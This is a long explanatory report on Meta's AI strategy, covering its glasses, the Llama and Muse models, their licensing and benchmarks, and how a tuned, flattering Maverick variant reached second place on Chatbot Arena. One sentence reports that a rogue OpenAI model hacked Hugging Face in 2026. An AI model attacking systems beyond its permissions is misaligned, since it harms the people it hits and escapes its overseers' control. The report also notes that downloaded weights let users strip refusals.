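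Meta's defenders answer that the same work is now producing hardware for AI. An assistant in glasses can see and hear what the wearer does, which an assistant on a phone in a pocket can't. Years of work on small cameras, displays, batteries and wristbands gave Meta a lead in building such devices, and sales in 2025 suggest people want them.

This account is partly hindsight. Zuckerberg told investors in April 2024 that he used to think glasses would need full holographic displays to become mainstream, but that demand for AI glasses without a display had changed his mind. The best-selling glasses owe little to virtual reality. They contain cameras, microphones, speakers and a wireless link to a phone, and Meta could have built something similar without Quest, Horizon Worlds or a new company name. The argument is stronger for the Ray-Ban Display and its wristband, which did come out of the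 expensive research, but Meta has yet to show that either sells in large numbers.

The glasses are also still limited as AI hardware. In September 2025 Meta described an assistant that would be available all day without a spoken command, but at the time the battery allowed only an hour or two of continuous use. Most of Meta's glasses also need a phone nearby, so they still depend on Apple and Google, which the plan in the 2015 email was meant to avoid.

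Sales are also far from covering the costs. If Meta made $100 of profit on each additional pair of glasses, it would have to sell 150 million more pairs a year to offset the loss it expects in 2027. That is about twenty times the number sold in 2025. Meta could become profitable sooner by cutting research or by earning money from the assistant instead of the frames.

Meta's bet on virtual worlds has failed, and it used perhaps half the money. Its bet on owning the device that comes after the phone could still succeed, but so far has produced one popular product and no profit. Success increasingly depends on software, because people who buy screenless glasses for the AI are mostly buying an assistant to talk to, and they will stop using it if its answers are worse than those on their phones.

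## Why did Meta give its language models away, and why did it stop?

Facebook had employed AI researchers for almost eight years when it renamed itself after the metaverse. In December 2013 it founded a lab, Facebook AI Research (FAIR), under Yann LeCun, a New York University professor who had pioneered a kind of neural network used to recognize images. FAIR published its papers and much of its code, which helped Facebook hire academics who didn't want to work in secret.

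FAIR's most influential product was PyTorch, a free software library that came out in early 2017. Training a neural network requires working out how a small change to each weight would affect the model's error. PyTorch does this automatically for networks that researchers write as ordinary Python programs. Much of the field adopted it, including OpenAI in 2020. Facebook benefited because new hires already knew its software and chipmakers made their products work well with it. So Zuckerberg had seen the company gain from giving away AI technology before it had a language model to release.

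### From Galactica to Llama 3.1

On November 15, 2022, Meta put a demo of Galactica online. Galactica was a language model trained on scientific papers, textbooks and encyclopedias, and Meta offered it as a tool for summarizing research and drafting articles. Users soon posted examples of its output, including racist text and fluent articles full of invented facts, and Meta took the demo down after three days.

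OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Like Meta's Galactica, ChatGPT invented facts, but OpenAI presented it as a general conversation partner and had trained it with human ratings to be helpful and to refuse some requests. Meta had promised scientific accuracy, which Galactica could not deliver. By then Meta could build large language models, but it had not found a way to offer one to the public.

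Meta offered its next language models, called Llama, to researchers instead. It trained fairly small models on a lot of text to make them cheaper to run, since a developer pays to train a model once but pays to run it every time someone uses it. In Meta's tests, the 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, on most benchmarks.

Meta sent Llama's weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. On March 3, 2023, a week after Meta announced the model, someone posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download them. Meta got the site Hugging Face to remove copies, and the code-sharing site GitHub to remove a script that downloaded the model, but it couldn't delete copies people had already downloaded. Within two weeks, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published llama.cpp, a program that ran Llama on an ordinary laptop, and Stanford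 researchers had turned the smallest version into a chatbot called Alpaca for less than $600. Outsiders had improved Meta's model without being asked or paid, and when Meta released Llama 2, it invited them to improve that model too.

| Model | Release | Parameters (billions) | Training text (tokens) | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | February 2023 | 7, 13, 33, 65 | Up to 1.4 trillion | Approved researchers only, no commercial use |
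| Llama 2 | July 2023 | 7, 13, 70 | 2 trillion | Commercial use, but no training of rival models on its output |
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 8, 70 | 15 trillion | As for Llama 2, plus a "Built with Meta Llama 3" label |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | 8, 70, 405 | 15 trillion | As for Llama 3, but users could train other models on its output |

In 2022, DeepMind researchers worked out how to divide a fixed training budget between the size of a model and the amount of text it is trained on. By their rule, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 needed about 200 billion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Meta used 75 times as many, and the model was still improving. The rule gives the best model for a given training budget but doesn't include the cost of running it, which mattered a great deal to Meta because it planned to offer an assistant to billions of people.

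From Llama 2 on, companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission to use the models. The consultancy IntuitionLabs notes that the Llama 4 license applied this test on the release date, so it affected a few very large companies but not a start-up that grew later. Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* let other users copy, modify and redistribute the models without paying royalties. Meta called the models open source, but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of that term, disagreed because Meta's terms excluded some users and uses.

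Llama 3.1 405B was the closest Meta came to the best closed models in this period. The scores below, in percent, are from Meta's own tests in July 2024.

| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 88.6 | 88.7 | 88.3 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 89.0 | 90.2 | 92.0 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 73.8 | 76.6 | 71.1 |
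| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 51.1 | 53.6 | 59.4 |

Llama trailed Claude by eight points on the hardest science questions but was otherwise close. The competing models had come out in May and June, so Meta was only a month or two behind on most of these tests. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and it took a large lead in mathematics and science.

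### Zuckerberg's argument

Zuckerberg published a letter with Llama 3.1 that made the case for open weights. He compared Llama to Linux, the free operating system that displaced most commercial versions of Unix, and gave several reasons why openness would be good for Meta:

1. Meta doesn't make its money by selling access to AI models, so it loses little revenue by giving them away.
2. If Llama becomes a shared standard, outsiders will build tools and chips that make it cheaper to run, for Meta as well.
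3. If open models stay near the frontier, no rival can cut Meta off from the technology or dictate terms, as Apple had done with phones.
4. Competitors gain little from any one release, because better models will soon replace it anyway.

Zuckerberg concluded that Meta should publish even its best models. There was a precedent, as Facebook had published its server designs since 2011. He said this had saved the company billions of dollars, because suppliers standardized on the designs and prices fell.

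In April 2024, however, Zuckerberg had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would stop releasing weights if a model became so capable that releasing it would be irresponsible.

### Meta started selling models

The claim about revenue was mostly true in 2024. Meta did want a share of the proceeds when large cloud companies resold Llama, as Zuckerberg told investors in July 2023, but he expected the amounts to be small.

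Having no business selling its models had been a reason for Meta to open them, but by October 2026 it was selling access to them directly. Developers pay to use Muse Wonder through the Meta Model API, a connection for other companies' software, and subscribers to its programming agent Muse Code get the stronger Muse Wonder Full, according to Fried (2026), in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*. This business gave Meta a reason to keep its models closed. If it published Wonder's weights, any hosting company could sell the same model without having paid to train it, and competition would push the price down toward the cost of running it.

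### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, published the weights of its R1 model on January 20, 2025. R1 reasoned at length before answering and came close to OpenAI's o1 on many tests. DeepSeek's license allowed almost any use, including by companies of Meta's size.

DeepSeek had built R1 on an earlier model, V3, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its many sub-networks to process each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token, while Llama 3.1 405B uses all 405 billion. DeepSeek reported 2.8 million hours of chip time for V3's training, and Meta reported 30.8 million for Llama 3.1 405B, on a slightly better chip. Yet V3 scored higher on most tests. These figures leave out failed experiments, salaries and the extra training for R1, so DeepSeek's total costs weren't necessarily eleven times lower. But Meta had clearly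 used far more computation than it needed to for a model of that quality.

The Information reported that Meta set up several teams of engineers to study how DeepSeek had done it. Zuckerberg told investors that Meta hoped to adopt some of DeepSeek's advances, and that the world's open standard should be American. Llama 4, released that April, didn't win back the lead.

DeepSeek's success both supported and damaged the case for openness. Meta could learn from DeepSeek's published methods, as Zuckerberg had hoped a shared ecosystem would allow. But DeepSeek had also learned from Meta. Its first language model largely followed Llama's design, and two of the six smaller models it trained on R1's answers were modified versions of Llama. Zuckerberg's claim that competitors would gain little therefore looks too optimistic, although V3's most important savings came from DeepSeek's own work.

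DeepSeek also showed that Meta might spend money trying to make its open models the standard, only for another company's to become the standard instead. Chinese developers have since dominated open-weight models, with Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Z.ai's GLM among the leaders, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Unveils New 'Open' AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026).

### Shared tools and dependence on rivals

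Zuckerberg was right that outsiders would build good tools, but few of those tools depend on Llama. Gerganov's llama.cpp, for example, now runs models from many developers, including Meta's latest open one. Meta can therefore benefit from cheaper and faster software even when the most popular open model is Chinese. It can also support that software without giving away its best models. In October 2026 it published code for running and further training an open Muse model (PyTorch, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026).

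The claim about dependence has a gap, because having a good model of its own protects Meta from its rivals whether or not it publishes the weights. If Meta's model falls behind, someone else's open model is what helps. Something like this happened in 2025. In December, Bloomberg reported that Meta was using open models from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba to help train its next one. Meta's earlier releases may have encouraged others to publish, but Meta couldn't count on that.

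Customers of closed models do face some of the risk Zuckerberg described. In the summer of 2026, a rogue OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Hugging Face defended itself with a Chinese open-weight model because closed models restrict cybersecurity work, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). The open model was useful because no supplier could limit what Hugging Face did with it, but it didn't have to come from Meta.

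### The turn to closed models

Zuckerberg softened his position on open models in July 2025, a month after founding Meta Superintelligence Labs. In a letter on "personal superintelligence", he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open. Meta released the division's first model, Muse Spark, on April 8, 2026, and announced it in *Introducing Muse Spark*, but did not make the weights available to download.

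Meta returned to open weights that August with a much smaller model, Muse Glimmer. It has 30 billion parameters and runs on a Mac or a PC with a single consumer graphics chip, according to Davison (2026), in *Meta launches open AI model*. Meta used distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, to give Glimmer some of the abilities of Muse Spark, which it kept closed. Glimmer learned to reproduce the probabilities that Spark assigns to every possible next token. These probabilities contain more information than the token that actually came next, so a small model can learn more from the same text.

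Glimmer's Apache 2.0 license is more permissive than any Llama license. It lets people use, change and sell the model with few conditions, and it doesn't limit the number of users. Meta could offer these terms because a model of this size doesn't compete with the ones it sells. BNN Bloomberg reported that Zuckerberg used the release to ask the US government for policies that would help American companies lead in open weights.

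When Meta launched the Wonder models on October 12, it would not say whether it would open any of them. "We're still committed to open source," Alexandr Wang told Fried. Three days later Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 42 billion of its 816 billion parameters for each token. *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) reports that Meta started from Muse Spark 1.2, which it released in August, and added safety training. By October Meta was already offering customers Muse Spark 1.3 and Wonder.

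*Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Wang has said Meta generally keeps its most advanced models closed for security and performance reasons. Security is a serious concern because people who download a model's weights can remove the checks Meta uses to block dangerous requests on its own servers. They can also train the model to stop refusing such requests, and Meta can't recall the copies.

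Security is only part of the explanation. Meta requires a separate agreement from large companies that sell Muse Spark Open as a hosted service. Riley puts the threshold at $20 million of revenue over 12 months, while *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) puts it at $20 million a month. At either level, the rule does much more to protect Meta's income than to stop misuse. Commercial motives also fit the timing, since Meta opened Spark 1.2 once it had better models to sell.

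Kitson connects the release to the European Union's AI Act, which exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risks. This is a weak explanation for Muse Spark Open. European Commission guidance denies the exemption to models whose licenses require separate commercial agreements, and Meta also forbids military and critical infrastructure uses. The explanation fits Glimmer better because Glimmer has an Apache license.

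### Meta's place in open weights

Muse Spark Open is the strongest American open-weight model by a clear margin, as Meta advertises in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) and Lambert agrees. In Meta's own evaluation on JobBench, a test of agents, it scored 61.8, compared with 31.1 for Inkling, from the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab, and 27.2 for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

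Muse Spark Open scored 39 on the Intelligence Index, which the independent firm Artificial Analysis calculates by combining the results of many benchmarks. GLM 5.3 scored 45 and Kimi K3 scored 44 (Aleinikov, 2026, *Muse Spark Open vs GLM 5.3 vs Kimi K3*). Kimi K3 had by then been out for three months, so Meta was at least that far behind the best open models. Lambert estimates that Muse Spark Open's release still cut the gap between American and Chinese open models roughly in half.

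The gap depends on the task. Kimi K3 scored 85 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a programming test, while Muse Spark Open scored 76.4. But Muse Spark Open had the highest score of the models Meta compared on MCP-Atlas, which tests whether an agent can work out which of 220 software tools to use and in what order. Aleinikov found that it was also cheaper to run, at $0.84 per task on the Artificial Analysis tests, while the two Chinese models cost about $2. A company that runs millions of routine tasks might reasonably prefer it.

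Lambert says Western open models also tend to attract far more users than Chinese models of similar size and quality, but thinks the license is the factor most likely to limit Muse Spark Open's adoption. Its conditions cover the model's output and modified versions, so it is legally unclear whether developers can train other models on that output. Lambert expects many people to ignore the license and Meta to pursue only flagrant violations. That may be enough for hobbyists, but large companies' lawyers will be harder to satisfy, and those companies can use Qwen, Kimi or GLM instead.

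Meta could probably take the lead in open-weight models immediately by publishing the weights of Wonder, which Lambert ranks close to the best closed models from OpenAI and Google. But it would then be giving away the product it has just begun to sell.

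## What was Llama 4, and why was it received so badly?

In January 2025, days after DeepSeek published R1, Zuckerberg told investors that "our goal for Llama 4 is to lead" (excerpted by the programmer and blogger Willison, 2025). He also reported good progress on a larger version and on models that reason at length before answering.

Meta released the first Llama 4 models on Saturday, April 5, 2025. Large companies rarely launch important products on a weekend, and many people had expected Llama 4 at LlamaCon, Meta's developer conference on April 29. The AI Economy's *Meta Launches Llama 4 Scout and Maverick* (2025) mentions an earlier report that Meta had postponed the launch several times because the models missed the company's technical targets.

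Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, collected the reactions in *Llama Does Not Look Good 4 Anything* and called them by far the most negative he had seen to a model release. A year later, Fortune (2026) wrote that Llama 4 had been "widely panned as a dud".

### Three models, two of them released

Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), described three models. Meta released Scout and Maverick for download that day and previewed Behemoth, which it was still training.

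| Model | Active parameters (billions) | Total parameters (billions) | Experts | Claimed context (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 17 | 109 | 16 | 10 million |
| Maverick | 17 | 400 | 128 | 1 million |
| Behemoth | 288 | Nearly 2,000 | 16 | Not given |

Scout and Maverick accept text and images and support 12 languages, according to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a paper that gathers the public technical details.

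The Llama 4 models were Meta's first to use a mixture-of-experts design, which DeepSeek had used for V3. A language model passes each token through a series of layers. In Maverick, every second layer contains 129 small networks, called experts. One expert processes every token, and a router, another small network, picks one of the other 128 to process each token as well. The remaining 127 aren't used for that token.

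Maverick therefore uses about 4% of its parameters for each token. Llama 3.1 405B has about as many parameters but uses all of them, so it needs about 24 times as much arithmetic per token. Maverick's design doesn't reduce memory use, though. Any token may need any expert, so the computer has to keep all 400 billion parameters loaded in memory.

### Too big for home computers

That trade-off suits a company with many users, because their tokens go to different experts and most of the memory is in use at any moment. Someone who runs a model at home has one conversation at a time and must buy memory that is mostly idle.

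Hobbyists often compress a model to four bits per parameter, which lowers its quality somewhat. Scout compressed this way needs about 55 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card of the time, has 24. *Initial impressions of Llama 4* (Willison, 2025) quotes the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who pointed out that even two of these cards could not hold Scout. An expensive Mac could, and one user got 47 tokens a second on one, using 61 gigabytes of memory. The smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, needed only about 4 gigabytes at the same compression.

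Nathan Lambert, a former Meta researcher, argued in Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025) that Meta had copied the model sizes of companies that sell access to their models, although its own audience ran models themselves. Users of LocalLlama, a Reddit forum named after Meta's models, were among the unhappiest with the release. Academics, another part of that audience, are also usually short of memory, and they value a family of models in many sizes because it lets them study what changes as models grow. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 came in seven sizes, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

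Willison hoped that smaller versions would follow, as they had with Llama 3. Meta teased one called "Little Llama", according to Engadget's *Meta's 'Behemoth' Llama 4 model might still be months away*. But in August 2026, Meta's developer page for the family, *Llama 4*, still offered only Scout and Maverick.

### Meta's tests and other people's

Meta claimed that Maverick beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on many benchmarks, and matched the latest DeepSeek V3 in reasoning and programming with less than half the active parameters. The table below compares Meta's scores for Maverick with independent scores from Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*, LayerLens' *Llama 4 Maverick on LiveCodeBench* and The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

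| Test | Meta's score | Independent score | Score of another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 69.8% | 67% | Llama 3.1 405B: 51% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 43.4% | 45.4% | – |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, 2025 version | – | 50 | DeepSeek V3: 53 |
| Aider Polyglot (writing and correcting code) | – | 16% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning: 64.9% |
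| Fiction.liveBench (stories of 120,000 tokens) | – | 28.1% | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 90.6% |

(Meta's page labels the 69.8% as a document-reading test that already has its own row. The notes below mention GPQA Diamond, which has none, so the label is probably a mistake.)

When Meta and outside testers ran the same test, they got similar results. But Maverick looked much worse on tests that Meta had left out of its announcement.

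The Aider result did the most damage to Llama 4's reputation among programmers. Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* explains that the test consists of 225 of the hardest exercises from the teaching site Exercism, in six programming languages. A model that fails an exercise sees which checks its program failed and gets a second attempt. Maverick solved 16%, slightly less than a Qwen programming model with 32 billion parameters. An OpenAI model released nine days after Llama 4 solved 32%. *Aider Polyglot leaderboard results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet* (Willison, 2025) reported in February that Claude had solved 64.9%, but that model could use 32,000 tokens to think about each problem.

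Maverick's respectable LiveCodeBench score is consistent with this. LiveCodeBench tests whether a model can write a program to solve a self-contained puzzle, whereas Aider also tests whether it can edit existing files and fix its own mistakes, as an agent working on real software must.

Maverick's results on other tests were mixed. On LiveBench, a broad test, it came just behind Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the models Meta said it beat. Mowshowitz found that it did badly in a creative-writing comparison and lost to the older Llama 3.3 70B in two other comparisons. It also scored only 4% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, but the OpenAI model that did twice as well on Aider got the same score, so the result isn't much evidence of a problem specific to Llama.

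Some early scores were too low because of the testers. Artificial Analysis had been marking answers wrong when a model wrote "The best answer is A" instead of using the expected format. After it accepted that wording, Scout rose from 36 to 43 on its index and Maverick from 49 to 50. That put Maverick level with GPT-4o and three points behind DeepSeek V3. (The index has since changed, so these numbers can't be compared with the scores of Meta's 2026 models.)

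Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one ranking, places Maverick 15th of the 101 models it tracked at the time of release. That was decent for an open model, but far from the top.

### Accepting ten million tokens and using them

Scout's most striking feature was its context, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Its limit was 10 million tokens, roughly 75 novels of 100,000 words each, up from 128,000 tokens for Llama 3.

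Meta had trained Scout on texts of at most 256,000 tokens, so the claim depended on the model handling texts 39 times longer. This is hard because most of Scout's layers track the order of tokens using a signal that changes with each token's position, and a very long text contains distances between tokens that never came up in training. Meta left this signal out of some layers so that they would work the same way at any length. It also adjusted the model's attention, the calculation that determines how much each earlier token affects the next one. Without this adjustment, attention can be spread too thinly over millions of tokens to pick out the few that matter.

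As evidence, Meta showed that its models could find a "needle in a haystack", a short piece of information hidden in a long text. It also reported how well Scout predicted tokens across 10 million tokens of code. Lambert objected that passing the needle test is necessary for a good long-context model but not sufficient. A word processor's search function can also find a hidden sentence. Predicting code is weak evidence too, since much of a line can often be predicted from the few lines before it.

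Fiction.liveBench tests understanding instead. It has 36 questions about 30 stories, each in several lengths, according to Epoch AI. To answer, a model must follow changes over time and separate what a character knows from what the reader knows. At 120,000 tokens, about 1% of Scout's advertised limit, Scout got 15.6% right and Maverick got 28.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 90.6%, though the comparison isn't entirely fair because it reasons before answering and the Llama models don't. But Maverick also did no better than Llama 3.3 70B, a non-reasoning model released four months earlier.

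Meta's own results on a test called MTOB point the same way, since the models could accept a whole book but gained almost nothing from its second half. In the test, a model reads a grammar book for Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, and then translates between Kalamang and English. When translating from English, Maverick scored 54.0 with half the book and 50.8 with all of it. In the other direction, its score hardly moved, from 46.4 to 46.7. Scout did slightly worse with the whole book in both directions.

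Few people could have tried an input of 10 million tokens anyway. A model stores intermediate results for every token it has read, so long inputs fill up memory. Meta's instructions gave a limit of 1.4 million tokens on eight H100s, Nvidia's data-center chips. Willison found that in the first days, the companies that hosted Scout for paying users limited it to between 128,000 and 328,000 tokens.

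### Did Meta train on the test questions?

An anonymous post on 1point3acres, a Chinese-language forum in North America, accused Meta of training Llama 4 on benchmark questions and answers, which can let a model score well from memory. The writer claimed to work on Meta's models and said they had remained far behind the best open models. Company leaders then supposedly suggested mixing test questions into post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The writer had resigned, according to Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*.

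The post spread through Reddit, where many readers doubted it was genuine. VentureBeat's *Meta defends Llama 4 release against reports of mixed quality* called it unverified. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran Meta's generative AI group, denied the accusation: "that's simply not true and we would never do that." He blamed the uneven results on the hosting companies' software, saying Meta had released the models as soon as they were ready and the hosts would need several days to set them up properly.

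Al-Dahle's explanation was true in some cases. When Willison asked Scout to summarize an online discussion, one service returned nonsense that repeated until it reached the 20,000-token limit. Another service running the same model produced a short but sensible summary. Bad hosting is a less convincing explanation for the Aider result, because Epoch AI still lists Maverick at 16%, even though the hosts have had plenty of time to fix their software.

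The benchmark scores can't settle whether Maverick had memorized test answers. Outsiders reproduced Meta's GPQA Diamond score fairly closely, but they would also have done so if the model had memorized the answers. LiveCodeBench is more informative because its problems are dated. Meta's score covers problems from October 2024 to February 2025, and Maverick's training data ends in August 2024. That data can't include those problems, though Meta could in principle have trained the model on them later.

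Mowshowitz thought the accusation was probably false, but that test questions in the training data could have raised the scores without anyone meaning to cheat. Meta trained Maverick on about 22 trillion tokens, and any collection that large will contain copies of test questions unless the developer works hard to remove them.

Yann LeCun reopened the argument in January 2026, as he was leaving Meta, when he told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had picked whichever model scored better on each test, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. That practice misleads people about the model they can download, but it doesn't require training on the test questions, which was the original accusation. Many people still took his remarks as confirmation of it. LeCun had also had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama,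 by his own account in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

At least one of Llama 4's results came from a version that Meta had not released. An experimental chat model took second place on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. There is no public proof that Meta deliberately trained Llama 4 on test questions.

### What the models did well

Maverick was cheap. Artificial Analysis found a typical price of $0.24 per million input tokens and $0.77 per million output tokens, as little as a tenth of GPT-4o's price. For someone who sends three times as much text as they receive, that averages $0.37 per million tokens, within Meta's estimate of $0.19 to $0.49. Maverick also accepted images, which DeepSeek V3 did not.

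Maverick was also a real advance on Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI's figures show a rise from 51% to 67% on GPQA Diamond, and from 50% to 73% on a set of difficult mathematics problems. A common rule of thumb puts training computation at six times the active parameters times the number of training tokens. By that rule, Maverick took about one-sixteenth of the computation that Llama 3.1 405B did. This somewhat understates the computation behind Maverick, because it also learned from Behemoth, which took far more computation to train.

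Lambert was angry about the leaderboard but called the released Maverick "quite smart" and its benchmark scores solid. A company that wanted a cheap open model to read images and answer simple questions could reasonably have chosen it. Meta's own chatbot needed much the same qualities, which may be why Meta built the model this way. Maverick was a good budget model, but Zuckerberg had told people to expect the best one.

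### No reasoning model

Many of the strongest models in the spring of 2025 were reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. Developers train them on problems with checkable answers and reward the attempts that succeed. The models learn to work through a problem at length, find errors and try again.

Llama 4 arrived without a reasoning model, although Zuckerberg had told investors in January that Meta's reasoning models were looking good. Meta's website had only a "coming soon" page for one. Meta compared Behemoth only with other models that didn't reason. Lambert disagreed with this approach and wanted all models compared on each kind of task, because reasoning models often lead even on tests that don't call for reasoning, while other models rarely lead on tests that do.

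Reasoning makes a model slower and more expensive to run, so a model without it still made sense for quick replies in WhatsApp. But its absence was a serious weakness in mathematics and programming, where the best reasoning models had moved well ahead. Meta was also late to reasoning, which OpenAI had been using publicly for seven months.

### Behemoth

Behemoth might have repaired Meta's reputation. Meta called it one of the smartest language models in the world and said it beat GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics tests. But it trailed the reasoning models o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

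It was also a smaller increase in training compute over Llama 3.1 405B than its size suggested. A reader of Mowshowitz's article applied the rule of thumb to Meta's figures and got about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, only about a third more than for the older model. The reader put GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at around 3 × 10²⁶, six times as many. The rivals' figures are guesses, because their developers hadn't published them.

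Meta first planned to release Behemoth in April, in time for LlamaCon, then postponed it to June, and then to "fall or later". Dow Jones' *Meta Is Delaying the Rollout of Its Flagship AI Model* (2025) reported that training problems had held the model back. Engineers were struggling to improve it, and some staff doubted that it was enough of an advance to justify a release or that it would live up to Meta's public claims. Senior executives blamed the team that had built Llama 4.

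AI models kept improving after Behemoth was delayed, and the best score on GPQA Diamond has since reached 97%. Some researchers had wrongly seen the delay as a sign that progress was slowing everywhere, since OpenAI and Anthropic had also postponed large models.

Meta finished training Behemoth but was disappointed with its performance, according to BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*. Teams stopped testing it after Meta announced its new superintelligence lab in June 2025, Analytics India Magazine reported. By July, leading members of the lab were discussing whether to abandon Behemoth and build a closed model, according to a New York Times report quoted by Siegler. A Meta spokesperson said the company would continue to release leading open models but had never released everything it developed.

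Meta never released Behemoth, so outsiders never got to check the scores Meta had announced for it.

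## How did Llama 4 reach second place on a leaderboard?

When Meta released Llama 4, it announced that Maverick had scored 1417 on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by visitors' votes. Only Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher. But Meta had entered a version of Maverick that it did not release. The version people could download came 32nd when the site tested it.

University researchers launched the site in 2023. It took the name LMArena in 2024, became a company in April 2025, and has been called Arena since January 2026. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were by then using its scores to evaluate billions of dollars of investment. Second place therefore mattered a lot to Meta, whose last big model had fallen behind.

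### From votes to ratings

A visitor types any question and gets answers from two models, labeled only A and B. They can continue the conversation for as long as they like before voting that A is better, B is better, the two are tied, or both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that the site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so that visitors can't judge a model by its reputation.

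Counting wins would not produce a fair ranking, because a model that happened to meet weak opponents would win more often. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, explain that the site uses the Bradley-Terry model instead, a statistical method from 1952. It gives every model a rating and assumes that the difference between two ratings determines how often one model beats the other. On the scale the Arena uses, which comes from chess:

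P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

A program searches for the set of ratings that makes the recorded votes most probable. Two models with equal ratings should each win half of their decided contests. A model 100 points ahead should win 64% of them, and a model 400 points ahead should win 91%. These predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating would not change them. The method can rank two models that were never paired with each other if both were paired with some of the same models.

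Each rating has a margin of error, which shrinks as votes come in. Chiang and colleagues describe a rule in which a model's rank is one plus the number of models that beat it by more than these margins. Models too close to separate can therefore share a place.

The ratings show which answers people like, and those are not always the right ones. Conversations in the site's early data averaged only 1.3 turns, and probably few visitors checked a long answer line by line before voting.

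### Two versions of Maverick

Meta disclosed that it had entered a different model, but not prominently. In its announcement, it attributed the score of 1417 to an "experimental chat version", and it added in the small print that it had "optimized" this version "for conversationality". Readers noticed within a day or two, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). Willison, who had been impressed by the second place, told The Verge that the score was "completely worthless to me" because he couldn't use the model that had earned it.

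Two days after the release, the Arena's operators complained that Meta had not followed their policy as they understood it. They said Meta should have stated more plainly that it had tuned the experimental version to please human voters. They promised to change the policy and test the released version. They also published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, including the questions, both answers and the votes. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments "with all types of custom variants". The Verge noted that Meta had not explicitly broken the site's rules.

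By April 12, the released Maverick ranked 32nd on the leaderboard, behind older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta's Maverick model*. That ranking probably made Maverick look worse than it was. The Decoder pointed out that score differences on the Arena were often marginal, and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though few programmers would have preferred Qwen.

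### What the voters saw

The published contests showed that the experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers full of emoticons. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) measured how far these answers differed from the public version's. An AI model compared pairs of answers to the same question and judged which showed more of a given trait. Each trait's "strength" is 1 if the same model always shows more of it and 0 if the trait doesn't help tell the models apart. Comparing the Arena version of Maverick with the public one gave strengths of 0.97 for length, 0.96 for bold and italic text, 0.95 for enthusiasm and 0.92 for compliments to the user. The 0.97 for length means that the Arena version gave the longer answer in at least 97% of the pairs.

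On the same measure, the traits Arena voters in general preferred most were structured formatting, at 0.17, and length, at 0.16. Factual correctness came next at 0.11, while answers that were concise or admitted uncertainty tended to do worse. These correlations are weak, and a longer answer may win because it contains more useful information. Still, they show that a developer could gain votes by making a model wordier and more confident without making it more capable.

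The Arena had a partial remedy called style control, which estimates how much length and formatting affect votes and removes that effect from the ratings. With style control on, the experimental Maverick fell from second place to fifth, so length and formatting explain only part of its success. The rest could have come from better content, or from its enthusiasm and compliments, whose effect style control would largely leave in place.

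### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

At the end of April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) made a much broader criticism of the Arena. It combined several sets of records covering 2 million contests, 243 models and 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, a company that enters its own models on the leaderboard, as the paper acknowledges.

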